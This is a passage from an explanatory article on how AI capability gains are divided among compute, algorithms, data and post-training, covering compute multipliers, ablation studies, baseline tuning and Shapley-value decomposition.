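# How AI capability gains are attributed to compute, algorithms, data and post-training

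## What it means to attribute a capability gain

Attributing a capability gain means estimating how much each input to an AI system's development contributed to its improvement over an older system. Researchers usually distinguish four inputs: training compute (the amount of calculation that training takes), algorithms, data, and post-training (the further training that turns a raw model into a usable one). Developers seldom change only one. Between one large language model (a network that learns to predict text) and the next, a company will typically buy more chips, change the network's design, clean and enlarge the training text, and lengthen post-training. The difference between the two models' test scores measures the combined effect of these changes, but not how much each one contributed.

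The inputs also tend to grow together. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) cite figures showing that the training compute of the largest models has grown about fivefold a year and training datasets about 2.5-fold, while algorithmic efficiency has improved between twofold and sixfold. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) calls compute and algorithmic innovation "two tightly coupled forces", of which only compute is fairly easy to measure. Comparing two models can occasionally help separate the inputs' effects. OpenAI's GPT-5 outperforms GPT-4.5 on a range of tests although the company probably trained it with less compute, so more training compute probably does not explain the gain. Bengio and colleagues present the pair as a case of better algorithms, but better data or heavier post-training would produce the same result.

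### The inputs and their borders

Training compute is the easiest input to define. It is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). For language models, a rule of thumb is that compute $C \approx 6ND$, where $N$ is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and $D$ is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens therefore takes about $6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP.

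Algorithms include the network architecture, the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training) and settings such as the learning rate. Data means the amount and quality of the training material. Post-training follows pre-training, the long first stage on bulk data. It includes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and the training procedure rewards the good ones.

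Data filtering can be classed as either data or algorithms. If a developer writes a better program for removing junk web pages, then trains the same network on the same number of tokens, any gain could be credited to the program, which is an algorithm, or to the dataset it produces. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) counts tokens but does not measure their quality, so its estimates include gains from cleaner text as algorithmic progress. An essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, suggests that better data may account for most of what the literature calls algorithmic progress, although its author is not sure that the numbers add up. The essay groups algorithms and data together as "software", a term that avoids the problem of classifying filtering but does not distinguish between the two.

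Distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher", also makes it harder to attribute gains to compute. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI describes, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the teacher's training compute. This looks like a thirtyfold gain in efficiency if only the student's compute is counted. Including the teacher's compute brings the total to about 103% of what the teacher alone used, so the gain disappears for a single student, though a developer who distills many students from one teacher can spread the teacher's compute across them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) excludes distilled models from its analysis of compute because they draw on compute from outside the final training run. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*,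 instead classify teacher models as part of the developer's own technology, along with fine-tuning strategies and high-quality datasets.

Reinforcement learning can be counted as compute because it uses chips, as post-training because it is part of that stage, or as data because the model trains on its own attempts. An analyst who counts it as compute and one who counts it as post-training will report different shares for the same model. Outsiders can rarely convert one figure into the other, since developers publish little about how much compute post-training uses. The boundary between post-training and earlier training may also disappear. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) describes one algorithm for training on both fixed text and text that models generate, instead of a separate algorithm for each stage. A model trained entirely this way would have no obvious point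 at which post-training began.

What is described as one change can be several changes made together. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026), a study of five kinds of change to a small language model, compares complete optimizer recipes, in which the learning rates and the grouping of parameters change along with the optimizer. This is sensible, because a new optimizer may perform badly with the old one's settings, but it means that the resulting gain should be attributed to the whole recipe rather than to the optimizer alone.

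### Scaling laws, compute multipliers and effective compute

To compare a better algorithm with a bigger training run, researchers need a common unit, and they usually choose compute. The conversion rests on a scaling law. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token of text it has not seen before, so lower is better. Some of the loss will never go away, because text is partly unpredictable. The remainder, the reducible loss, shrinks as training compute grows. In the simplest form of the law,

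$$\text{reducible loss} = A \times C^{-\alpha}$$

where $C$ is training compute, and $A$ and $\alpha$ are constants that researchers fit to a series of training runs. Ho and colleagues start from a fuller version with separate terms for parameters and tokens; the one-term version assumes that the developer divides extra compute sensibly between the two. Bengio and colleagues report that such patterns have held across six orders of magnitude of model size. They also warn that these are observed regularities, which could break down beyond the range that anyone has tried.

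Suppose $\alpha = 0.1$, chosen for easy arithmetic, and an old system has a reducible loss of 1.00 at $10^{22}$ FLOP. Ten times the compute would multiply the loss by $10^{-0.1}$, reducing it to 0.79. If a new optimizer instead reduces the loss to 0.90 with compute still at $10^{22}$ FLOP, the old system would need $m$ times the compute to match it, where $m^{-0.1} = 0.90$, so $m = 0.90^{-10} \approx 2.9$.

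That 2.9 is the optimizer's compute multiplier, the factor by which an improvement reduces the training compute needed to reach a given performance. Some authors call it the compute-equivalent gain. The blog essay *Compute Multipliers* equates a 20% efficiency gain with having 20% more chips, whether the gain comes from an architecture, a dataset or an optimizer. Effective compute is training compute times the multiplier, here $2.9 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. The multiplier is meaningful only relative to a stated reference model, in this case the system with the old optimizer.

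The multiplier of nearly three for a 10% cut in reducible loss depends heavily on the exponent. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the same cut gives $0.90^{-20}$, or about 8.2. When extra compute reduces loss only slightly, it takes a lot of compute to match even a modest improvement. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes the same effect in its own statistical model, where a smaller estimated benefit from compute leads to a faster estimated rate of efficiency gains. Two analysts can therefore agree on every measured loss and still disagree about the multiplier if they estimate different exponents.

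Suppose next that the new system has the new optimizer and ten times the compute. Its effective compute is 29 times the old system's. On a logarithmic scale, which turns multiplication into addition, the extra compute accounts for 69% of that rise and the optimizer for 31%, whichever came first. This split depends on the optimizer having the same multiplier at $10^{23}$ FLOP as at $10^{22}$, and some improvements have multipliers that vary with scale. It also depends on measuring the gain in logarithms of compute. In units of loss, the extra compute removes 0.21 if it comes first and 0.19 if it comes after the optimizer, because by then less loss is left to remove.

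Papers also differ in what they count as effective compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) defines it as training compute times algorithmic efficiency and treats data as a separate input. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that pre-training increases effective compute more than tenfold a year, then multiplies that rate by three to include post-training, a figure based on an informal estimate by the AI company Anthropic. A forum post, *Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training*, divides effective compute into compute and compute efficiency, and alternatively into hardware and hardware efficiency. If engineers get more operations per second out of the same chips, the first split counts the gain as more compute and the second counts it as better use of hardware.

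### A running example

In the last example, the optimizer and the extra compute barely affected each other. Real inputs often interact more, and an invented example shows what happens when they do. An old system and a new one differ in compute, algorithms and data but have the same post-training. In this example, someone has built every combination of old and new inputs and given each the same test. The gains over the old system are as follows.

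| Inputs in their new state | Gain over the old system (test points) |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Compute | 20 |
| Algorithms | 10 |
| Data | 5 |
| Compute and algorithms | 60 |
| Compute and data | 35 |
| Algorithms and data | 20 |
| Compute, algorithms and data | 90 |

The share of the 90-point gain attributed to compute depends on the order in which the new components are swapped into the old system. If compute goes first, it adds 20 points, algorithms then add 40, and data add the last 30, so compute appears to contribute least. If data go first, they add 5 points, algorithms then add 15, and compute adds the last 70. Compute's share rises from 22% to 78%, even though the two systems and every number in the table are the same. Depending on the order, the contribution of algorithms ranges from 10 to 55 points, and that of data from 5 to 30.

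The order in which inputs are swapped in matters because each input increases the gain from the other. New compute alone adds 20 points and new algorithms alone add 10, but together they add 60. The extra 30 points are an interaction, which appears only when both inputs are new, and there is no more reason to credit it to one input than to the other. Swapping in one input at a time credits it entirely to whichever comes second. Knowing the order in which a laboratory actually adopted the two changes would not settle the attribution, because that order has no bearing on how they work together. One response is to average each input's contribution over all possible orders, which gives its Shapley value.

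Interactions of this size also occur in real models. *How2Everything* (2026), a study of how well language models write step-by-step instructions, applied the same post-training recipe to copies of the open model Olmo 3 7B taken from different points in its pre-training. Reinforcement learning added 3.56 points to the copy that had completed 10% of pre-training and 20.33 points, almost six times as much, to the copy that had completed all of it. This is one model family and one kind of task, so the ratio may not carry over to other models. Still, nobody can state the recipe's gain without specifying the model it was applied to.

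### Three questions that share a vocabulary

The question "How much is due to compute?" can be about a past gain, the differences among many models, or a future in which compute stops growing. Much of the apparent disagreement in this field comes from comparing answers to different versions of this question.

**What made the new model better than the old one?** This question is about the gain between two particular systems, like the 90 points in the table. Mertens and colleagues compare the best-scoring models at the start and end of their data, Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 used nearly 5,000 times as much training compute, and they find that this increase is enough to account for the entire rise in score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

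Claims that AI systems help build their successors can be misread as attributions of a capability gain. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, lists no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development as a finding. In November the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called such self-improvement a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models, according to *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026). Both could be true, because the finding is about the speed of research as a whole and the remark is about the quality of a group of models. Neither divides the gain among the inputs. When an AI assistant designs a better architecture or writes better training data, it contributes to the new model through the algorithms or the data.

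One kind of attribution explains why scores differ across many models, most of them far from the frontier. Mertens and colleagues find that compute explains 32% of the variation in performance across all 809 models in their dataset, and 80–90% for frontier models. Both numbers come from the same regression. An input's share of the variation depends on how much that input varies in the sample, so a factor that every model has in common explains none of the differences between them, however large its effect. Shared algorithmic progress raised effective compute 7.5-fold over the period they studied, yet it explains only 3–10% of the variation, largely because models from the same months all benefited from it.

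Attributing a past gain to its inputs does not predict how fast progress would continue if one input stopped growing. In the running example, a system with new algorithms and new data but old compute gains 20 points instead of 90. That result describes a system built from existing algorithms, data and compute, so it does not imply that progress without more compute would run at two-ninths of its former pace. A laboratory that could not get more chips would presumably look harder for better algorithms, but it would have less compute for testing them. Records of past models provide little evidence about such cases. Epoch AI points out that they do not even show how GPT-4 would have performed with ten times the compute and the techniques of its day.

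Published expectations about how slower compute growth would affect progress differ less than they seem to. Mertens and colleagues think that frontier progress may slow significantly if compute growth does. Barnett, in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimates the compute used to develop 36 pre-training innovations and concludes that caps on compute alone would be unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) argues that hardware limits could slow progress but would not prevent every gain from algorithms. Barnett's conclusion concerns the supply of new algorithms, while Mertens and colleagues are discussing the performance of the best models. Under a cap on compute, researchers could keep developing new algorithms at the same rate while the best models improved more slowly.

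## Swapping and ablating one input at a time

The most direct way to learn what an input contributed is to move it from one system to the other and run the result. This can be done with computer hardware and software, since a program from 2001 will often run on a new machine, and a new program may, with some effort, run on a machine from 1999. The best-documented swaps come from fields older than language modelling, where researchers had kept the old programs and agreed on standard test problems.

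### Old programs on new machines

A SAT solver takes a logical formula made up of true-or-false variables and looks for values that make the whole formula true. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) compared three solvers from 2016–2019 on a 1999 Pentium III computer with three solvers from 1996–2003 on a 2019 server. It also tested the old solvers on the old machine and the new solvers on the new one. The test used 200 formulas, with 15 minutes allowed for each. The table gives the number of formulas solved by at least one of the three solvers, with the average per solver in brackets.

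| | Machine from 1999 | Machine from 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers | 87 (53) | 124 (80) |
| New solvers | 124 (94) | 198 (191) |

The teams tied at 124 on the best-of-three count, but the new software on the old machine won 94 to 80 on the average. Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms mattered at least as much as hardware.

The other two cells show how much the split between hardware and software depends on the order of the upgrades. On the best-of-three count, either upgrade alone adds 37 formulas, but both together add 111, so whichever comes second adds 74. Hardware therefore accounts for a third of the gain if it is upgraded first and two thirds if it is upgraded second, and the same is true of software. The interaction may be larger than measured, because the new solvers on the new machine left only two formulas unsolved.

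Some solvers gained far more from the new machine than others. The old solver siege solved 37 formulas on the old machine and 93 on the new one, while the even older Grasp went from 73 to 76. MapleSat19, the winner of a 2019 solver competition, solved 195 formulas on the new machine but only 77 on the old one, the fewest of any new solver. Fichte and colleagues aren't sure why, but they suspect that its developers had tuned it heavily for modern hardware. If so, some of the gain that appears to come from better algorithms comes from a better fit to newer machines.

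The set-up also excluded some of the progress from the comparison. Both machines ran modern operating systems and compilers, because old versions of Linux lack the drivers for new hardware. The researchers allowed only solvers that use a single processor core and capped memory at 512 megabytes, so the new machine couldn't use its extra cores and memory, two of its main advantages. They also chose formulas that old solvers had some chance of solving, and a different set could have produced a different winner.

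A second case is linear programming, which finds the best values for many quantities under linear constraints. It can be used, for example, to find the cheapest way to fill a list of delivery orders. In mixed-integer programming, some of the quantities must be whole numbers, which makes the problem much harder. Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, estimate that over two decades hardware became about 20 times faster at such problems. Algorithms improved by a factor of about 9 for linear programs and about 50 for mixed-integer ones, so the total speed-ups were about 180 and 1,000.

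To measure the hardware factor, the researchers ran one old solver on 33 linear programs, first on a Pentium III and then on a modern desktop processor. The modern processor was 21 times as fast on average, with a range from 16 to nearly 47. A test with a different algorithm gave a speed-up of 20 times, although the new machine ran at half that speed when its other cores were busy. For the algorithm factor, they ran old and new solvers on the same modern machine and compared the fastest solver from each era on each problem.

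The hardware factor of 20 and the algorithm factor of 50 can be multiplied even if hardware and algorithms interact, because the two measurements follow a single path, from the old solver on the old machine, to the old solver on the new machine, to the new solver on the new machine. For any one problem, the speed-ups of the two steps multiply to the total with or without an interaction. The calculation does assume that the hardware factor carries over from the problems and solvers of the hardware tests to those of the algorithm test. This is a big assumption for mixed-integer programs, because the factor of 20 comes from linear programs and network-flow problems.

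The split between the two factors is less reliable than the total, because any interaction between hardware and software is counted in the second step, under "algorithms". The new solvers could use eight processor threads, newer processor instructions and far more memory. The old solvers could use little of this, so part of the 9 and the 50 comes from hardware that only the new solvers can use. Running the new solvers on the old machine would show how large that part is, but modern 64-bit programs do not run on it.

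No speed-up can be calculated for problems that the old solvers never finish. The factor of 50 comes from the 105 mixed-integer problems, out of 339, that both old and new solvers could solve within a day. In the newest collection of 240 problems, no old solver could solve 149 of them, even on the modern machine, while the new solvers needed 104 seconds on average. Counting each failure as the full time allowed gives a speed-up on that collection of 37 with a one-hour limit and 335 with a 24-hour limit, and adding penalties for failure raises it above 8,000. Koch and colleagues sensibly report the speed-up and the number of newly solvable problems separately. A compute multiplier has the same problem when no affordable amount of compute would bring the old model to the new one's performance.

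### How an ablation works

To test a single design choice in a language model, researchers usually start with the new system and put one old part back. The procedure has five steps.

1. Train the complete new model and record its loss as the compute adds up.
2. Revert one component to its older version and leave everything else new.
3. Retune the learning rate for the altered model, since the setting that suits the new version may not suit the old one.
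4. Choose a loss threshold that every version of the model reaches.
5. Divide the compute that the altered model needs to reach the threshold by the compute that the complete model needs.

If the complete model reaches the threshold after $1.0 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP and the altered model after $1.4 \times 10^{15}$, the component has a compute multiplier of 1.4. The threshold cannot be lower than the lowest loss the weakest version reaches, because that version would then have no result to compare.

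An ablation measures a part's last-in contribution, which is the gain lost by removing that part while the others stay new. In the running example, last-in contributions are far larger than first-in contributions, which are the gains from adding one part to the old system.

| Input | Added alone to the old system | Removed alone from the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 20 | 70 |
| Algorithms | 10 | 55 |
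| Data | 5 | 30 |
| Sum | 35 | 155 |

The new system is 90 points better than the old one, but neither column adds up to 90 because the inputs interact. Compute and algorithms together produce an extra 30 points, compute and data an extra 10, and algorithms and data an extra 5. Having all three new adds another 10. The separate gains total 35 points, the pairs add 45, and the final 10 brings the total to 90.

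Adding one input to the old system produces no interactions, so the first column misses all 55 points that come from them. Removing compute from the new system destroys compute's own 20 points and every interaction that involves compute, which is another 50. Removing algorithms instead also destroys the 30-point interaction between algorithms and compute, so the column counts that interaction twice. It counts every pair's interaction twice and the three-way interaction three times, for a total of $35 + 2 \times 45 + 3 \times 10 = 155$. An analyst who ablated only compute could correctly report that the new system loses 70 of its 90 points without it. But 70 is not compute's share, because the same method gives algorithms 55, and the two add up to more than 90.

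### Ablations of a small Transformer

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* applies this procedure to the Transformer, the network design behind most current language models. The experiments use a tiny model with 3.6 million parameters and a loss threshold of 5.3. Transformers reach that loss with about $10^{15}$ FLOP, roughly one ten-millionth of the paper's figure for a leading training run in 2023. For each ablation, the researchers tried three learning rates, and more if the best one was not the default.

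| Newer component | Older component | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization before each block | Normalization after each block | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimizer | SGD, a simpler optimizer | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding | Sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU activation function | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm, a simplified normalization | Layer normalization | 1.09 |
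| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Other common schedules | under 1.05 |

Normalization rescales the numbers that pass through the network, and position encoding marks each token's position in the text. An activation function is the non-linear step between layers. None of the changes to these components doubles efficiency by itself.

The researchers also built a "Retro" Transformer that combined the old activation function, normalization, position encoding and learning-rate schedule. If the separate effects multiplied, it would need 3.55 times the compute of the modern version, but it needed only 1.33 times as much. They then compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the earlier design that reads text one token at a time. Multiplying the gains from the separate steps gives 21.7, but the measured gain is 7.9.

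The paper explains the gap by analogy with the Ford *Model T*. A *Model T* engine may run far worse in a modern car than it did in the original, because nothing around it fits. The same would be true of the old gearbox or brakes. Anyone who tested the parts this way, one at a time, would overestimate how much each new part had improved the car.

The LSTM comparison mostly repeats the first confirmation. Dividing 21.7 by 3.55 and 7.9 by 1.33 both give about 6, which is the factor for the step from the LSTM to the Retro Transformer. The whole disagreement, a factor of about 2.7, comes from the four reverted components.

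Multiplying may also overstate the gain by less than that. The figure of 1.33 comes from curves fitted to models of many sizes. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports in a footnote that, on individual training runs, the Retro Transformer needed 2.7 times the compute and the LSTM 5.9 times. The paper has no fitted curves for most of the single components, so 2.7 is arguably the fairer comparison with 3.55. Using it reduces the LSTM step to 2.2 and the predicted total to about 7.8, compared with 5.9 measured. Multiplying then still overstates the gain, but by about 30% instead of nearly threefold.

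Unequal tuning could account for some of the remainder. The Retro Transformer was tuned over eight learning rates at each of 11 model sizes, more thoroughly than the single ablations were. A model with one old part and slightly wrong settings would look worse than it should.

### Adding parts instead of removing them

When removing parts one at a time costs more than removing them together, the parts are probably complementary: each works better in the presence of the others. In that case, adding the parts one at a time to the old model should err in the other direction. With two parts the algebra is simple. Let $J$ be the compute multiplier for both parts together, and $a$ and $b$ the multipliers for each part added alone to the old model. Removing the first part from the new model leaves only the second, so it costs a factor of $J/b$, and removing the second costs $J/a$. The product of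 the removals is

$$\frac{J}{b} \times \frac{J}{a} = \frac{J^2}{ab}$$

which is larger than $J$ exactly when $ab$ is smaller than $J$. With more than two parts, interactions among three or more can break this rule, so the pattern of removals is a sign of what additions would do and not a guarantee.

The formula also gives a rough check on the Transformer result, if we assume the four old components behaved like two. With a joint multiplier of 1.33 and a removal product of 3.55, $ab$ would be about 0.5, so at least one modern component would have made the old Transformer worse. That is possible, but with a joint multiplier of 2.7, $ab$ would be about 2, which is more plausible.

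One experiment tested the same changes both by adding them and by removing them. *Speedrunning Tabular Foundation Model Pretraining* (Öztürk, Pfefferle and Hutter, 2026) describes an open contest to train a small model for tables of data to a fixed accuracy in the shortest time on one graphics chip. One record used a bundle of changes to cut the time from 54.4 minutes to 10.1, a speed-up of 5.4. The researchers added six of the changes one at a time to the old version, then removed them one at a time from the new version. The times convert into the following factors.

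| Change | Speed-up when added alone | Slow-down when removed alone |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate ten times higher | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| Rewritten attention code | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Wider network with fewer attention heads | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Three switches to lower-precision arithmetic, multiplied together | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Product of all six | 4.2 | 9.4 |

The measured 5.4 lies between the two products, as expected if the parts are complementary. The learning rate has the largest effect, which is almost twice as large in the new version as in the old. The arithmetic changes instead help less once the other changes are in place, though their effects are small enough to be noise. These measurements are of wall-clock time on one machine, not FLOP. The six tests also leave out one change in the bundle, to the placement of normalization, which may account for some of the 5.4.

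Noise is a serious problem at this scale. In a later record, Öztürk and colleagues tested a new normalization method by itself and saw the time fall from 7.57 minutes to 6.32. But when they reran the unchanged starting code 41 times, its median time was 6.06 minutes, which would make the new method look slightly harmful.

Parts can also replace each other. Koch and colleagues describe both patterns in their solvers. One simplifying step may remove some variables and so allow another step to remove more. But when a developer switches one feature off, the remaining features often make up for part of the loss, so a single ablation understates how useful the feature is. If two features were perfect substitutes, removing either one alone would not reduce performance, and an analyst who relied on such ablations would conclude that neither had contributed.

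*Rethinking LLM Advancement* measures first-in contributions in a language model. The researchers added improvements one at a time to a scaled-down version of GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI. They trained every version for 50,000 steps at two sizes, about 50 million and 110 million parameters. The compute multiplier is 50,000 divided by the number of steps the improved model needed to reach the plain model's final loss.

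| Addition | Multiplier, smaller model | Multiplier, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three, measured together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| All three, by multiplication | 3.65 | 1.92 |

Multiplying the separate gains predicts the combined gain well here, with an error of about 5%. The measured gain is slightly smaller than the product in both models, whereas it would be clearly larger if the parts were strongly complementary. The test covers essentially two components, so it does not refute the Transformer ablations. FlashAttention does the same attention calculation faster, which saves time without reducing the number of training steps. Its multiplier of 1.06 in the smaller model probably indicates roughly how noisy the other figures are.

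The paper also tested two changes to attention, the mechanism by which each token draws on the others. Multi-query attention and sparse attention made training less efficient in the smaller model, with multipliers of 0.67 and 0.52. In the larger model the multipliers were 0.93 and 0.96, which are hard to reconcile with the losses in the same table. Sparse attention finished at a loss of 3.418, well below the plain model's 3.542, and a model that beats the target within its 50,000 steps should have a multiplier of at least 1. The multi-query result has the same problem on a smaller scale.

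Josephson (2025), one of the researchers, adds in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the experiments measured only pre-training loss, not useful abilities, and treated the data as fixed.

Both projects tested rotary position encoding, and estimates of its value differ. The ablation gives 1.44, and the additions give 1.87 and 1.35. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* also derives 1.7 from published results, by comparing a model that has rotary encoding with a larger one that performs about as well without it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an earlier report of gains between 10% and 30%, and its researchers expect the benefit to depend on the length of the text sequences, which were only 128 tokens long in their tests. So even for one well-known component, the multiplier depends on the model around it and on the test conditions.

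### Tuning the baseline

A badly tuned baseline is the largest threat to all these measurements. Every training run depends on hyperparameters, settings the developer chooses in advance, such as the learning rate and the batch size (how much text the model processes between adjustments). If researchers tune the new method carefully but leave the old one on its default settings, the multiplier includes the benefit of the tuning.

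*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) shows how much tuning the baseline can matter. Many papers claim that a new optimizer is 1.4 to 2 times faster than AdamW, the standard optimizer for language models. Several of them used the same AdamW baseline, with settings from OpenAI's GPT-3. For a model of about 100 million parameters, changing only the learning rate made that baseline up to twice as fast, a speedup as large as those claimed for most of the new optimizers.

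Comparing optimizers with the same settings is also unfair. The Lion optimizer works best with a weight decay (a setting that keeps the parameters from growing too large) of about 0.6, while AdamW works best with about 0.1. Wen and colleagues therefore tuned 11 optimizers separately. They varied one setting at a time, kept a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated the process until no change lowered the loss by that much. After tuning every setting this way for small models, they retuned only the settings whose best values changed with scale, then extrapolated those values to a model with 1.2 billion parameters.

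To turn a loss into a speed-up, they fitted a curve for AdamW at each model size,

$$L(D) = \alpha D^{-B} + \beta$$

where $D$ is the number of training tokens and the other symbols are fitted constants. The curve shows how many tokens AdamW would need to match a rival's loss, and the speed-up is that number divided by the tokens the rival used. No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW. At 1.2 billion parameters the best were only 1.1 times as fast, with no improvement on tests of ability. Since these optimizers can also add up to 10% to the cost of each step, which a count of tokens ignores, most of that last advantage could disappear in practice.

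The case of the optimizer Soap supports the diagnosis. The paper that introduced it was one of the few whose researchers had tuned AdamW independently. Wen and colleagues found that its claimed speed-up of 1.4 was closer to their own measurements than any other paper's claim.

Tuning can go wrong in less obvious ways. The developers of another optimizer, Sophia, did search for the best learning rate for AdamW, but their software did not completely shuffle the training data, which made that rate much lower than it would otherwise have been. With properly shuffled data, Wen and colleagues found no significant advantage for Sophia in models below half a billion parameters.

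The result also depends on when in training researchers make the comparison. A training run normally ends with a gradual reduction of the learning rate, during which the loss curves of two optimizers can cross more than once. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend comparing only finished runs. The multipliers in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* do not meet this standard, because they depend on when an improved model passes the target partway through its run.

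Later estimates of the gain from a better optimizer still vary. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), the optimizer Muon with ordinary weight decay is again about 10% more efficient than AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters. A variant that directly controls the size of the weight matrices keeps a 20–30% advantage, which grows with longer training. The variant also reached a lower loss than AdamW at 8 billion parameters, although the researchers picked the settings for both runs by hand. The gain in the first study was therefore small partly because of how people were using Muon.

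*Survey of Optimizers* (2026) recommends against averaging such results. One speed-up may be measured in tokens and another in steps, FLOP or seconds, and the target may be a final loss, an intermediate loss or a test score. For example, in the larger of the two GPT-2 models, FlashAttention had a multiplier of 1.00 in training steps but cut training time from 484 minutes to 320.

Public speed contests have further weaknesses as evidence for attribution. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026) points out that an entry in a well-known language-model contest may change the optimizer and the network design together. A new record therefore cannot be credited to either. The runs are also short, and the best optimizer for a short run is often not the best for a long one.

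Fair tuning takes a lot of compute. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) lists nine groups of settings to tune for a strong AdamW baseline, from the learning rate to numerical precision, and calls for comparable tuning budgets for the baseline and the optimizer being tested against it.

In an ablation, the old component is usually at a disadvantage because the model around it has modern settings and researchers typically retune only the learning rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives an example from its LSTM baseline. The published recipe for LSTMs includes dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training. With the learning rate tuned in both cases, a small LSTM reached a loss of 6.5 with dropout and 5.9 without it. On the paper's own scaling curve for LSTMs, closing that gap would take roughly eight times the compute. If the researchers had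 followed the published recipe, this one setting could have inflated the Transformer's advantage by about as much as the entire 7.9-fold gain they measured.

The same paper warns that undiscovered "golden" hyperparameters might narrow the remaining gaps. This happened with SGD, which researchers long considered unsuitable for Transformers until a 2025 study found settings that brought it close to AdamW. Researchers also spent years working out how best to scale Transformers, while the paper reports finding very little published work on scaling LSTMs, so some of the Transformer's measured advantage may come from the extra tuning.

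## Shapley values and the division of interactions

In the running example, the first-in contributions total 35 points and the last-in contributions 155, while the actual gain is 90. The Shapley value assigns contributions that always add up to the actual gain. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953 for games in which players win something together and have to divide it. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967), he described it as an unbiased measure of a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". For an AI system, the players are the inputs, the prize is the gain in performance, and a coalition is any set of inputs in their new state.

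### The calculation

The method calculates what each input adds when it changes from old to new, then averages that amount over every order in which the inputs could change. Three inputs have six possible orders.

| Order of change | Compute adds | Algorithms add | Data add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute, algorithms, data | 20 | 40 | 30 |
| Compute, data, algorithms | 20 | 55 | 15 |
| Algorithms, compute, data | 50 | 10 | 30 |
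| Algorithms, data, compute | 70 | 10 | 10 |
| Data, compute, algorithms | 30 | 55 | 5 |
| Data, algorithms, compute | 70 | 15 | 5 |
| Average | 43.3 | 30.8 | 15.8 |

Each row adds up to 90, so the averages do too, apart from rounding. The general formula for the contribution of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $n$ is the number of inputs, $v(S)$ is the gain when only the inputs in the set $S$ are new, and the sum runs over every set that does not contain $i$. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $i$. With three inputs, it is 1/3 when nothing comes before compute, 1/6 when only algorithms do, 1/6 when only data do, and 1/3 when both do. Compute's contribution is therefore

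$$\tfrac{1}{3}(20) + \tfrac{1}{6}(60-10) + \tfrac{1}{6}(35-5) + \tfrac{1}{3}(90-20) = 43.3$$

The same numbers come from splitting each interaction equally among the inputs that take part in it.

| Source of the gain | Points | To compute | To algorithms | To data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each input alone | 35 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| Compute with algorithms | 30 | 15 | 15 | |
| Compute with data | 10 | 5 | | 5 |
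| Algorithms with data | 5 | | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| All three together | 10 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Total | 90 | 43.3 | 30.8 | 15.8 |

The two methods agree because each order credits an interaction entirely to whichever of its inputs is added last. Compute is added after algorithms in half of the orders and before them in the other half, so each gets half of the 30 points from their interaction. Each of the three inputs is added last in a third of the orders, so each gets a third of the 10 points from the three-way interaction.

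An input can receive a large share even if it has no effect by itself. *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition* (Audoly, McGee and colleagues, 2025) works through an equation in which one variable matters only when multiplied by another. The variable still gets half of the product. By the same rule, an optimizer that helped only when combined with a new architecture would get half of their joint gain.

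Economists have used the method for decades to divide up inequality, poverty and other outcomes that do not break down into separate sums. *Decomposition procedures for distributional analysis* (Shorrocks, 2013) set out a general framework that treats the factors behind an outcome as the players. Audoly and colleagues list later uses, including the causes of differences in wealth and the drivers of swings in firms' output. They also point out that the method divides only the difference from a reference case. If the old system in the running example scored 5%, those 5 points would not be divided.

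### What the axioms require

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four conditions, or axioms.

*Efficiency* means that the contributions add up to the whole gain. It is unrelated to how efficiently a model uses compute.

*Symmetry* requires that two inputs receive equal credit if they add the same amount in every situation. If new algorithms and new data always had identical effects, an analyst could not give one more credit because it cost more or came from a more prestigious team.

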